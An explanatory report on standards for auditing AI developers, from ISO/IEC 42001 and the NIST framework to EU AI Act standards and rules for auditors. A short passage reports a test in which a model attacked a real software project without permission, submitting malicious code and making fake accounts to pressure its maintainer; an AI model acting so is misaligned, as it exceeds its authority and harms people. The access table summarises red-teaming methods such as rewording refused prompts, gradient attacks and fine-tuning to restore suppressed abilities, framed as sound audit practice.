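# Auditing standards for AI systems, and whether auditing a company's controls can replace inspecting its models

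## What an audit is and what an AI auditor can be shown

An audit is an independent check of a claim or practice against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. It serves people who rely on the claim but cannot check it themselves. For example, a bank that lends to a retailer cannot count the stock in every warehouse, and a hospital that buys an AI system cannot watch the developer test it. Financial auditors work under detailed standards and regulatory oversight. The rules for AI auditors are newer and less detailed, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, keep much of the relevant evidence private.

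### The five elements

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international standards for auditors, calls this kind of work an "assurance engagement". Assurance is the confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives to those who rely on it. IAASB (2021) lists five elements of an engagement: three parties, a subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. The list comes from a framework, not a standard, so auditors cannot claim to have complied with it, though the framework is still in the IAASB's handbook (IAASB, 2025). ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, recommends the five elements for structuring an audit when nobody has yet written a standard for the subject, as is often the case with AI.

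Suppose a developer states: "We release no model until it has passed its safety tests and the head of safety has signed off."

The three parties are the developer, which is responsible for the release process; the auditor; and the users of the report, who might be customers, insurers or a regulator. The IAASB allows the developer to be one of the users but never the only one. A misstatement is "material" if it could reasonably influence the users' decisions. Launching a model after it failed a test for help with bioweapons would influence them, but a signature that arrived an hour late on a minor update probably would not.

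The audit covers the release process over some period, say a calendar year. Auditors would call the release rule an internal control, which is a rule, procedure or technical measure that an organisation uses to prevent or detect a specified failure. The audit does not assess whether the models are safe. A developer whose tests are far too easy could still truthfully claim to have followed its release rule. The conclusion applies only to the period audited, since an auditor who reports on a process ordinarily offers no view on whether it will keep working.

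Criteria make the claim specific enough for two auditors to judge it alike. They define what score counts as a pass, and whether "release" includes a preview for one large customer or use by the company's own staff. The IAASB expects criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and it rules out vague descriptions of expectations. A rule that counted only public launches would be incomplete if users of the audit report also cared about what the company ran internally. A pass mark that the developer chose after seeing the scores would not be neutral.

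The auditor needs evidence that includes a full list of releases, the test results for each one and the time of each signature. The IAASB's rules of thumb, which have exceptions, treat a record made at the time as more reliable than a manager's later recollection, direct observation as more reliable than asking, and material from outside the company as more reliable than material from inside. So an auditor would rather take the list of releases from the servers' deployment logs than from the release manager, and rerun a test than read its result.

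Last comes the written report, in which the auditor states a conclusion in a form that tells users how much confidence lies behind it.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors distinguish two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, because auditors test samples, internal controls have limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The auditor words the conclusion positively, as in "In our opinion, the developer complied with its release rule in all material respects." Limited assurance is lower, and the auditor words the conclusion negatively, as in "Nothing has come to our attention that suggests the developer broke its rule." Limited assurance ranges from just enough to be useful to just short of reasonable assurance, so readers learn little from the label alone.

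For limited assurance on the release claim, an auditor might read the policy, interview the release manager and compare launch dates with test dates. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would first work out how the claim could be false (an unlisted release, a backdated signature, a relabelled failed test). The auditor would then design checks for each possibility, tracing releases back to the original test output.

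Two of IAASB's rules matter a great deal for AI. First, if "safe" is too vague a criterion for a reasonable-assurance audit, it is also too vague for a limited-assurance one. Second, an auditor cannot switch from reasonable to limited assurance because evidence proved unobtainable, for example because the developer withheld its logs halfway through the audit. If the developer imposes a restriction that keeps the auditor from evidence the agreed level requires, the auditor cannot give a clean conclusion and must qualify it, decline to give one, or in some cases withdraw.

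In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a finer scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for frontier developers. An audit at the lowest level typically takes a few weeks and relies heavily on the company's own statements. The researchers loosely estimate its cost at $300,000 to $600,000 and concede that some other fields would not call it an audit. The second level, which they match to reasonable assurance, takes months, might cost $1 million or more, and rests mainly on direct evidence. In their sample conclusion for this level, which closely resembles the release claim, the auditors reproduced the company's internal capability tests and confirmed that it followed the release gate for one deployment. Even then, the auditors assume that what they sampled is typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them. The top two levels would remove most of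 that trust through years of monitoring and full access to the models, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought neither level was yet feasible.

### Who audits, and what is not an audit

The terms "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" describe the auditor's relationship to the auditee, the organisation being audited, but they are used in two ways. In its draft auditing guidelines, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) classes internal audits as first-party and a company's audits of its suppliers as second-party, while third-party audits include those by certifiers. (The final edition, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), came out in May 2026.) Under this usage, a bank that inspects the AI developer it buys from is performing a second-party audit.

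Researchers on algorithmic bias classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the organisation they audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people and organisations in AI auditing, defines a second-party auditor as a contractor of that organisation and a third-party auditor as one that has no contract with it. This distinction has caused disputes. For example, two academics examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and tested it on deliberately biased data. The company marketed the result as a third-party audit. Many researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

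Choosing an auditor involves a trade-off between access and credibility. Internal teams can see nearly everything, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results. The news organisation ProPublica, by contrast, had no contract with Northpointe, which sold a score that predicts reoffending. ProPublica analysed the scores from outside and showed that they falsely flagged Black defendants as future reoffenders more often than white ones. This method can test a claim about outputs but not the release claim, because journalists cannot read a developer's sign-off records. For frontier AI, it is therefore more practical to use "third-party" in the ISO sense, meaning an auditor who is independent of the developer but sees private material under an agreement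 with it.

Several other activities resemble an audit. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for anything that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation behind it. An evaluation might find that a model completes a certain share of a set of hacking tasks. An auditor would judge whether that share is acceptable and whether the developer acted on it. Accountants also perform agreed-upon procedures, in which the client and the practitioner agree on the checks in advance and the practitioner reports the findings without an overall conclusion. Much commissioned model testing looks closer to this than to an audit, in which the auditor decides which checks to run and adds more if something looks wrong. IAASB asks practitioners not to use the words "audit" and "assurance" on reports that do not meet its description, but the AI field has not yet adopted this practice.

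In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to find out how it fails, much as penetration testers break into a company's network at its request. A successful attack proves that the system has a flaw, but a failed one proves little unless the reader knows how skilled the attackers were and how long they tried. Auditors can use both red-team results and evaluations as evidence. Certification comes at the end of the process, when a certifier checks an organisation or a product against a published standard and, if satisfied, grants a mark that buyers recognise, as the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories does for consumer products.

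### What an auditor can do with each kind of access

The evidence for an AI audit may lie inside the model or in the company's records. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by what an auditor can reach. The inside of a model consists of three kinds of numbers: weights, which are set during training; activations, which the model computes while running; and gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output.

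| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A way to send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more | Run test sets; write attacks by hand; let a program search for harmful outputs by trial and error; try attacks that worked on other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | All of the above, with the signals showing which attacks are getting closer |
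| De facto white-box | Full use of the model's internals through an interface, with no way to copy the weights | All of the above; compute attacks from gradients; study and alter activations; fine-tune the model |
| White-box | The weights, activations and gradients themselves | All of the above; copy the model and work on it elsewhere |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, logs, internal test results and staff | Trace a fault to a dataset or a decision; check which tests took place and what they found; aim new tests at known weak points |

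An auditor with black-box access sends the model prompts, either by hand or with a script. If the model refuses a request, the auditor rewords it and tries again, without knowing how close the last attempt came to working. An auditor with access to the model's gradients can calculate which change to the wording would make the forbidden answer more likely. An auditor with fine-tuning access can go further and train the model on a small set of examples to see whether an ability that the developer suppressed comes back.

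An audit's results also depend heavily on which version of the model the auditor receives. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have "helpful-only" versions, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests. Otherwise a low score on a dangerous task may reflect only the model's refusals, which makes it poor evidence of what a thief or a clever attacker could get from the model. They report that most outside evaluators still had only black-box access at the end of 2025.

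Of the types of access in the table, white-box access gives the deepest view of the model, but it is almost no help in checking the release claim, because weights and activations don't record who signed a form in March. Nearly all the evidence is outside the box. The auditor needs to query the model only to confirm that the version the developer tested is the version its customers now use. For a claim such as "this model cannot help a novice build a weapon", most of the evidence has to come from the model itself, and the signatures show very little.

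Auditors with access can also see only what the developer has kept. Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of an AI system, including the processes behind it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation. They distinguish it from transparency, which concerns what information is available about a system. A company might publish long reports on every model, yet if nobody saved the test logs, an auditor could not check whether it followed its release rule.

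### Why developers resist

Developers have several reasons to keep auditors out, most of which Brundage and colleagues take seriously. Training methods and model weights are worth a great deal to competitors, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas between them. Privacy law limits who may see some datasets, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from some information. Outsiders have the most cause to share developers' concern about security, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

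Companies' self-interest also influences the debate over what auditors should see. While lobbying the European Union on its draft AI Act in 2021, Google asserted that "there will always be better methods" for checking an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, and their comparison of techniques gives good reason to doubt it.

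The objection about theft applies most to handing over weights, and an interface that lets auditors use the weights without copying them answers much of it. The objection about trade secrets applies at least as much to outside-the-box access, because an auditor can remember a training recipe but not billions of weights. Companies in other industries manage comparable risks. Before a merger, for instance, a "clean team" reads the other side's secrets in an isolated environment and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. The technical equivalents for AI are less mature. The nonprofit OpenMined has tested a secure set-up for evaluations with the developer Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 it had done so only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

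### Model, system and organisation

The word "model" in the release claim raises a further difficulty, because a model is distinct from a system and from an organisation. A model is the trained network, in practice a very large file of weights. A system is the model together with what the developer builds around it: standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, and routing that determines which model answers which user. The organisation is the company that makes and runs the model and system, including its staff, computers, decision procedures and other models.

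An auditor can be right about one of these and still leave readers with a false belief about another, or about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor may correctly confirm that the developer tested its flagship model and that the head of safety signed off, while the company also runs an internal research version with wider permissions and no sign-off. Or staff may have run the tests with a strict filter that the product team loosened a month later. A model that refuses harmful requests one at a time may still carry them out when other software splits the work into many small steps. And protections on the public product don't stop a thief who can reach the weights on the training servers.

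Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main object of an audit, though they admit that this is hard to achieve. They are convincing about what a narrow audit misses. But an audit of the whole company can also miss problems, because a company can follow a careful process and still release a model with a dangerous ability that its tests never brought out.

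Three questions follow. Which standards exist for AI developers and their auditors? What goes wrong when a law or contract requires an audit without saying how to do it? Can testing a company's controls, examining its governance and questioning it through repeated rounds of disclosure replace inspecting the inside of its models?

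## Standards an AI developer can be audited against

A hospital that buys an AI system for sorting emergency patients could hold the developer to three kinds of criteria. A process criterion, which concerns how the developer works, could require it to test every version before release and keep the results. A safeguard criterion could require a filter that stops the system from recommending drug doses above a fixed limit. A performance criterion could require the system to recognise at least 98% of the strokes in an agreed set of cases.

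Each calls for different evidence. An auditor checks the process by reading test records and interviewing staff, and checks the safeguard by inspecting the filter's settings and trying to get an excessive dose past it. Checking the performance criterion requires running the cases and counting the results. As of December 2026, standards bodies have written a good deal about processes and are quickly adding safeguards. They mostly describe how to measure performance and leave others to set the pass mark.

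### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

The best-known process standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for how its product performs. Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can apply it. Outside certifiers, whose own standard is ISO/IEC 42006, can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001. Certification runs on a three-year cycle with annual surveillance audits, according to the reference page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*.

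The first three clauses of ISO 42001 cover preliminaries such as definitions. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the auditable requirements, which the compliance company Bastion outlines in *ISO 42001 Requirements*.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What an auditor might look for |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out whom its AI affects and which parts of the business the management system covers | A scope statement, and whether model training falls inside it |
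| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | A policy approved by top management; staff who know their duties under it |
| 6. Planning | Assess AI risks, choose controls and set objectives | A list of risks, with a reason for each control chosen or left out |
| 7. Support | Provide people, skills and documents | Training records; a system that keeps outdated procedures out of use |
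| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned risk and impact assessments | Dated assessments for systems launched that year |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor, internally audit and review the management system | Internal audit reports and minutes of management reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | A log of failures, with evidence that the fixes worked |

The title of Clause 9 can mislead because the clause concerns the performance of the management system, as the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* shows. A company can satisfy the clause by auditing and reviewing its own processes, regardless of how its models score.

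Clause 4 is the first to check when reading a certificate, because a company could certify the team that runs its chatbot and leave out the team that trains the model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, hold accredited certificates covering model development as well as products.

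The standard also has a set of controls in Annex A. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List* shows 38 controls under nine objectives, which range from data governance to dealings with suppliers. A company selects the controls that fit its risks and justifies any exclusions in a Statement of Applicability, which the auditor then examines.

Control A.6.2.4 requires an organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate its AI systems and to specify criteria for doing so. Suppose the developer that promised not to release any model until it had passed its safety tests adopts this control. Its procedure requires the safety team to set pass marks before testing begins, store the raw results and send a summary to the head of safety. The auditor reads the procedure, picks several of the year's releases and requests the file on each one. The auditor then checks that the pass marks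 are dated earlier than the results and that the summary matches the raw data.

If an update has test results but no pass mark, an auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 reports a nonconformity, and Clause 10 requires the developer to fix the gap and look for its cause. The auditor can also ask how the pass marks relate to the risks the company identified under Clause 6, but the standard sets no pass marks of its own for comparison.

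An ISO/IEC 42001 audit checks whether a company has management processes and whether it carried them out. Bodkin and colleagues slightly understate this when they describe the standard as auditing whether the processes exist. Their main criticism, that the standard does not address whether staff understand what they are building, is stronger. They point out that AI now writes most of the new code at several frontier developers. An engineer can approve a change without understanding it and still leave a valid approval record.

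### The NIST framework

In the United States, the usual reference point is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in January 2023. It is voluntary, and NIST offers no certificate for following it. The framework groups its recommendations under four functions: Govern (set policies and responsibilities), Map (work out how a system will be used and whom it could harm), Measure (test and track the risks) and Manage (decide which risks to address, and address them).

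Each function is divided into outcomes. One outcome under Measure is that the organisation demonstrates that a system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. NIST does not prescribe that tolerance, so two companies could follow the framework equally well while one accepts ten times as much risk as the other.

Companies and standards writers mostly use the NIST AI RMF as a shared vocabulary and as a basis for stricter documents. If a contract requires a supplier to be "aligned with the NIST AI RMF", someone first has to turn the framework's relevant outcomes into specific checks. Otherwise the auditor has only a vague description, which the IAASB does not accept as a criterion.

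The contract should also name a version of the framework, because the text may change. NIST had planned a formal review by 2028, but in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those changes would affect which risks the framework mentions but would not add a pass mark or a certificate.

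### Safeguards: the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a more technical set of criteria called the AI Controls Matrix. In June 2026 it released auditing guidelines for version 1.1, with separate instructions for different kinds of company. The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) are for companies that train models.

Many of the controls are still about process. For the control on secure development, the auditor interviews the people who build the models and reads their policies. The auditor then obtains a full inventory of the models the company developed or modified during the audit period and compares it with training logs and deployment records, which are likely to reveal any missing models. The auditor then selects a sample of models from the inventory, each of which should have gone through adversarial testing, a privacy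 evaluation and a bias assessment before release.

Other checks concern a specific technical measure. For example, an auditor can check whether the company digitally signs its model weights and validates them before deployment, which would reveal if someone had altered or swapped the file. This is close to a yes-or-no question, so two competent auditors should give the same answer.

The control on harmful inputs is harder to judge. It requires the company to validate, filter, change or block malicious prompts as necessary. Auditors confirm that a mechanism exists and that it covers attacks in other languages and in images. They also check that the company regularly runs red-team tests and improves the filter in response. But the guidelines refer only to "adequate coverage" and set no limit on the share of attacks that may get through. A filter that stops 80% of attacks might satisfy one auditor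 and not another. The Alliance advises auditors to apply professional judgment because the technology is changing fast.

A company can publish a self-assessment against the matrix in the Alliance's public registry, STAR for AI, and a higher tier of the registry builds on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Under the guidelines, an auditor checks that a model provider undergoes independent assessment at least once a year by obtaining its existing reports, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report (an accountant's report on a service company's controls). The auditor must also confirm that those reports covered the training environment.

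### AIUC-1 and repeated testing

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or editing files. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification, audits and insurance for agents, owns the standard. Schellman (2026), an audit firm announcing that it had become the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, listed the standard's six principles: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. It also named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 among the standard's foundations.

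Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 includes direct testing of the product. AIUC runs the agent through thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents and tests it again every quarter. For a customer-service agent, a scenario might be a message designed to get it to reveal another customer's address. Schellman collects and reports the audit evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate.

Quarterly retesting suits software that changes every few weeks better than a yearly audit does. AIUC also revises the standard each quarter, so certificates issued on different dates may reflect different requirements. A buyer should ask which edition applied and how many attacks can succeed against an agent before it loses its certificate.

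The same company writes the standard, runs the tests, grants the certificate and sells the insurance. Selling insurance gives it a financial reason to reject unsafe agents, since it may have to pay for their mistakes, but a certifier also earns more when more applicants pass. It is too early to tell which incentive is stronger.

### Standards for measuring results

A purer kind of performance standard specifies how to measure something. ISO and IEC's joint AI committee had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). The published standards include a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. The drafts include standards for measuring the accuracy of language systems and classifiers, and a series on testing AI.

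Measurement standards help auditors because "95% accurate" can describe systems that perform very differently. If 5 patients in 100 have a disease, a system that declares everyone healthy is 95% accurate but misses every case. A standard can specify which figures to report and how to calculate them. It can't sensibly set one pass mark for all uses, because an error rate that is acceptable in a spam filter may be unacceptable in a tumour detector. The buyer, a regulator or the developer has to set the pass mark for each use.

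Verma and colleagues also count the lack of standardised audit tools and metrics, including metrics for dataset quality, among the main obstacles to auditing AI. None of the major standards on Luxembourg's list is devoted to the abilities that worry people most about frontier models, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

### The European standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The European Commission requests them from two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it reviews each published standard against the Act and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. Providers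 who conform to a cited standard are then presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

By December 2026 the Commission had cited only one standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and the citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reporting. An auditor would look for much the same evidence as under ISO/IEC 42001 but would check it against a list of legal duties.

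CEN and CENELEC overstated the importance of EN 18286 when they declared in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "this standard changes everything." It is another process standard, and it gives a provider no presumption that the system itself is accurate, robust or secure. ISO/IEC 42001 also became a European standard in 2026, but the Commission has not cited it, so it gives no presumption at all.

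The remaining drafts would add more safeguard and performance criteria, covering risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and dataset quality. National members began reviewing the cybersecurity draft in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The logging standard is planned for May 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation, so even if the logging standard keeps to that schedule, providers may have only a few months to prepare after it is cited.

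The standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline of April 2025 and a later one, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). In October 2025 they decided that a draft could skip its final vote if national members supported it in the earlier consultation. Comments from that consultation would then go into the next edition (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This saves time, but a standard could carry legal weight while known objections to it remain unresolved. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman also pressed the Commission over how openly the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

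### Who checks a high-risk system

The EU AI Act requires a provider to complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system in the EU, by one of two routes. On the first, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act, then signs a declaration. The Act calls this "internal control", a term unrelated to the internal controls that auditors examine. On the second, a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated, examines the quality management system and the documentation, and can in some circumstances ask to see the model.

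Most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III fall under self-assessment. Within Annex III, notified bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. Verma and colleagues overstate that role when they write that notified bodies will evaluate systems used in employment and education. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will judge its own compliance. A company that sells remote face recognition needs a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them.

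AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, is assessed under those laws, with the AI requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by applying harmonised standards. The 2026 regulation keeps that option but requires the standards or common specifications to cover all of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. EN 18286 covers none of them, because it addresses Article 17, which places a duty on the provider and belongs to a different part of the Act. If the rules applied today, no manufacturer could avoid an outside assessor by relying on the cited standards.

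The rules do not apply yet. Most of the high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the same regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and delayed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers cited the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

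A system already on the market when the requirements take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027, for example, could stay on sale for years without a conformity assessment if its developer makes no significant design changes. Providers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

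### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to systems based on their use, so they mostly don't address whether a general-purpose model is dangerous. The Act has separate rules for such models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them, according to the European Parliament's briefing. The Commission instead points developers to a Code of Practice, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

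Under the code, a developer sets out its approach in its own safety and security framework. Among other things, the framework must describe who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance about it. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, adds that these people must get adequate staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor can check most of this from organisation charts, budgets and interviews.

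Many developers had written such frameworks before the code existed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counts twelve companies with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. These policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger protections. A typical threshold is the ability to help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

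These frameworks address severe dangers that the published standards barely cover, which is a good reason to audit against them. Their weakness is that the company being audited writes them. It can set a threshold that it doesn't expect to reach for years, or revise the framework when a model gets close to one. Some thresholds also use words like "significant" that the company must translate into tests and scores. An auditor would have to check such criteria against the IAASB's requirements before agreeing to use them.

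Even when a framework is specific enough to audit, the auditor has no agreed benchmark for how strict it should be. The audit report should at least identify the version audited and any changes made during the year, so that a company can't weaken its framework unnoticed and then pass the audit.

Governments may eventually supply an outside standard for audits. On 12 October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of the emerging challenges facing frontier developers. Companies cannot yet be certified against it.

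### A certified company with a failing model

Suppose a developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate tests its new chatbot on 500 harmful requests. Its procedure sets the pass mark at 90% refusals, the chatbot refuses 92%, and the head of safety signs the release form. The certifier finds that the developer set the pass mark in advance, kept the results and obtained the signature, so the process conforms to the standard.

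A bank then considers buying the chatbot. The bank requires that no more than 1% of harmful requests succeed after an attacker rewords them. Its testers send 1,000 reworded harmful requests, and 140 succeed. That 14% rate is far above the bank's limit, but the certificate is still accurate because it never covered this result.

The process could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 even if the chatbot had missed the developer's own target. The standard allows designated managers to accept the risk that remains after a company has applied its controls. If the developer's procedure lets the head of safety approve an exception, and the head of safety records the reasons, the certifier may well find nothing wrong.

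Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers model development. In a July 2026 test by AISI, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project without permission, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said that no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, so the test does not show how the public product would have behaved. It was still a serious failure of behaviour in a model from a certified company, and the ISO/IEC 42001 requirements would not have obliged a certifier to look for it.

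Conversely, a start-up with no written procedures might build a chatbot that easily passes the bank's test. The bank would then have good evidence about the version it tested but very little about the following month's update.

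## Standards for the auditors themselves

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the developer but none for the auditor, so a customer cannot use it to judge which of two audits deserves more trust. Suppose two firms audit the developer's release rule against the same criteria, and both conclude that the developer followed it. One firm sent an accountant who has never trained a model and who read the files on two releases that the release manager picked. The other firm picked twenty releases itself and sent a specialist, who reran some of the tests.

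Auditors work under standards that cover who may do the work, how independent they must be, how much evidence they need and what they must report. The established standards come from accounting and certification. People in AI have begun to write their own, but these are voluntary and much less detailed.

### Rules from accounting and certification

The IAASB's binding standard for this work is ISAE 3000, whose current edition dates from 2013. It applies to assurance on anything except historical financial information, so an accountant could use it to audit a release rule. In the United States, accountants follow the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which was published in July 2025 and adds requirements for AI. A company's internal auditors can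 follow the Global Internal Audit Standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), in force since January 2025.

| Standard | Competence | Independence | Evidence | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 | Training and practice in assurance; enough knowledge of the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion | An ethics code that forbids fees tied to the conclusion | Enough to support the promised level of assurance | A written conclusion, with the criteria, the level and a summary of the work |
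| AICPA attestation standards | Much the same, for certified public accountants | Independence from the company, with few exceptions | Much the same | An opinion or a limited conclusion |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | Knowledge of management systems and of AI across the team | No selling of advice on management systems | A two-stage audit, then yearly visits | A full report to the client; the certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks |
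| IIA standards | The skills each audit needs, in-house or hired | A head of audit who answers to the board | Enough to support the findings | Findings to management and the board |

These standards leave much to AI auditors' judgment. Under ISAE 3000, the partner in charge may bring in an expert, such as a machine-learning researcher, but must assess the expert's competence and objectivity and understand the field well enough to judge the work. The standard sets no minimum knowledge of AI. A partner who cannot tell a demanding red-team exercise from an easy one may accept the expert's conclusions without question. The auditor must also decide how many releases to sample and how many attacks to try against a filter. Financial auditors have decades of practice to help them settle such questions.

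Under AICPA standards, an "examination" gives reasonable assurance and a "review" gives limited assurance. Since 2022 the standards have also allowed a direct examination, in which the accountant measures the subject against the criteria without a prior claim from the company. That could suit AI, since Brundage and colleagues find that developers' claims are often too vague to verify. The AICPA has long barred accountants from performing reviews of internal controls, so an American accountant would have to give reasonable assurance on the release rule or fall back on agreed-upon procedures. The AICPA has been revising its attestation standards during 2026, so an audit contract should name the edition that applies.

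Certifiers visit twice before they grant a certificate, first to check the documents and then to check whether staff follow them. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant it. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for what the audit team must know about AI and how long the audit should take, but the team still has no duty to test a model. Outsiders also learn less than they would from an accountant's report, because only the client receives the certifier's list of faults.

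The ban on selling advice would rule out some arrangements that sound sensible. Farley and Lansang (2025) argue in *AI Auditing* for compulsory audits by professional auditors under government oversight. In their example, an auditor finds that an insurer's AI overcharges certain neighbourhoods because it uses old accident data. The auditor designs a fix and adds controls to the company's systems, and later audits check compliance. If the same firm did those later audits, it would be checking its own work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from giving this kind of advice, and anyone who advised a client while working elsewhere must wait at least two years before auditing that client.

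Internal auditors work for the company they audit, so they cannot be independent of it, but the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) has rules to protect them from the managers whose work they examine. Auditors cannot assess an activity they were responsible for within the past year, and an outside assessor reviews the audit department at least every five years. The IIA also publishes guidance on auditing AI, but following it is optional.

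*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a practical toolkit with interview questions for each person involved in building a system, a report template, and a rubric that grades both the development process and the system's results. The rubric would help an auditor avoid excusing poor results because the process was careful.

### Who checks the certifier

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means little if the certifier gives one to anyone who pays. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States, guard against this. They review the certifier's files, watch its auditors at work and can withdraw its recognition. Accreditation bodies must follow their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011.

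At the end of this chain, accreditation bodies evaluate one another under international agreements. In the EU, each member state also appoints a single national accreditation body and must monitor it. Elsewhere the arrangements differ, and certifiers can often sell certificates without accreditation, so buyers should check for it.

Each reviewer in the chain is further from the model than the last. The certifier reads the developer's test records, the accreditation assessor watches the certifier read them, and a peer reviews how the assessor works. All three could do their jobs well without discovering that the safety test was too easy. The developer also pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body.

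In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asked about a White House deal with AI companies, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that required it. The question is still fair, and financial auditing offers a stronger answer than accreditation does.

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with it. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. They review selected audits to check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The PCAOB can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its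 rules and budget. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers.

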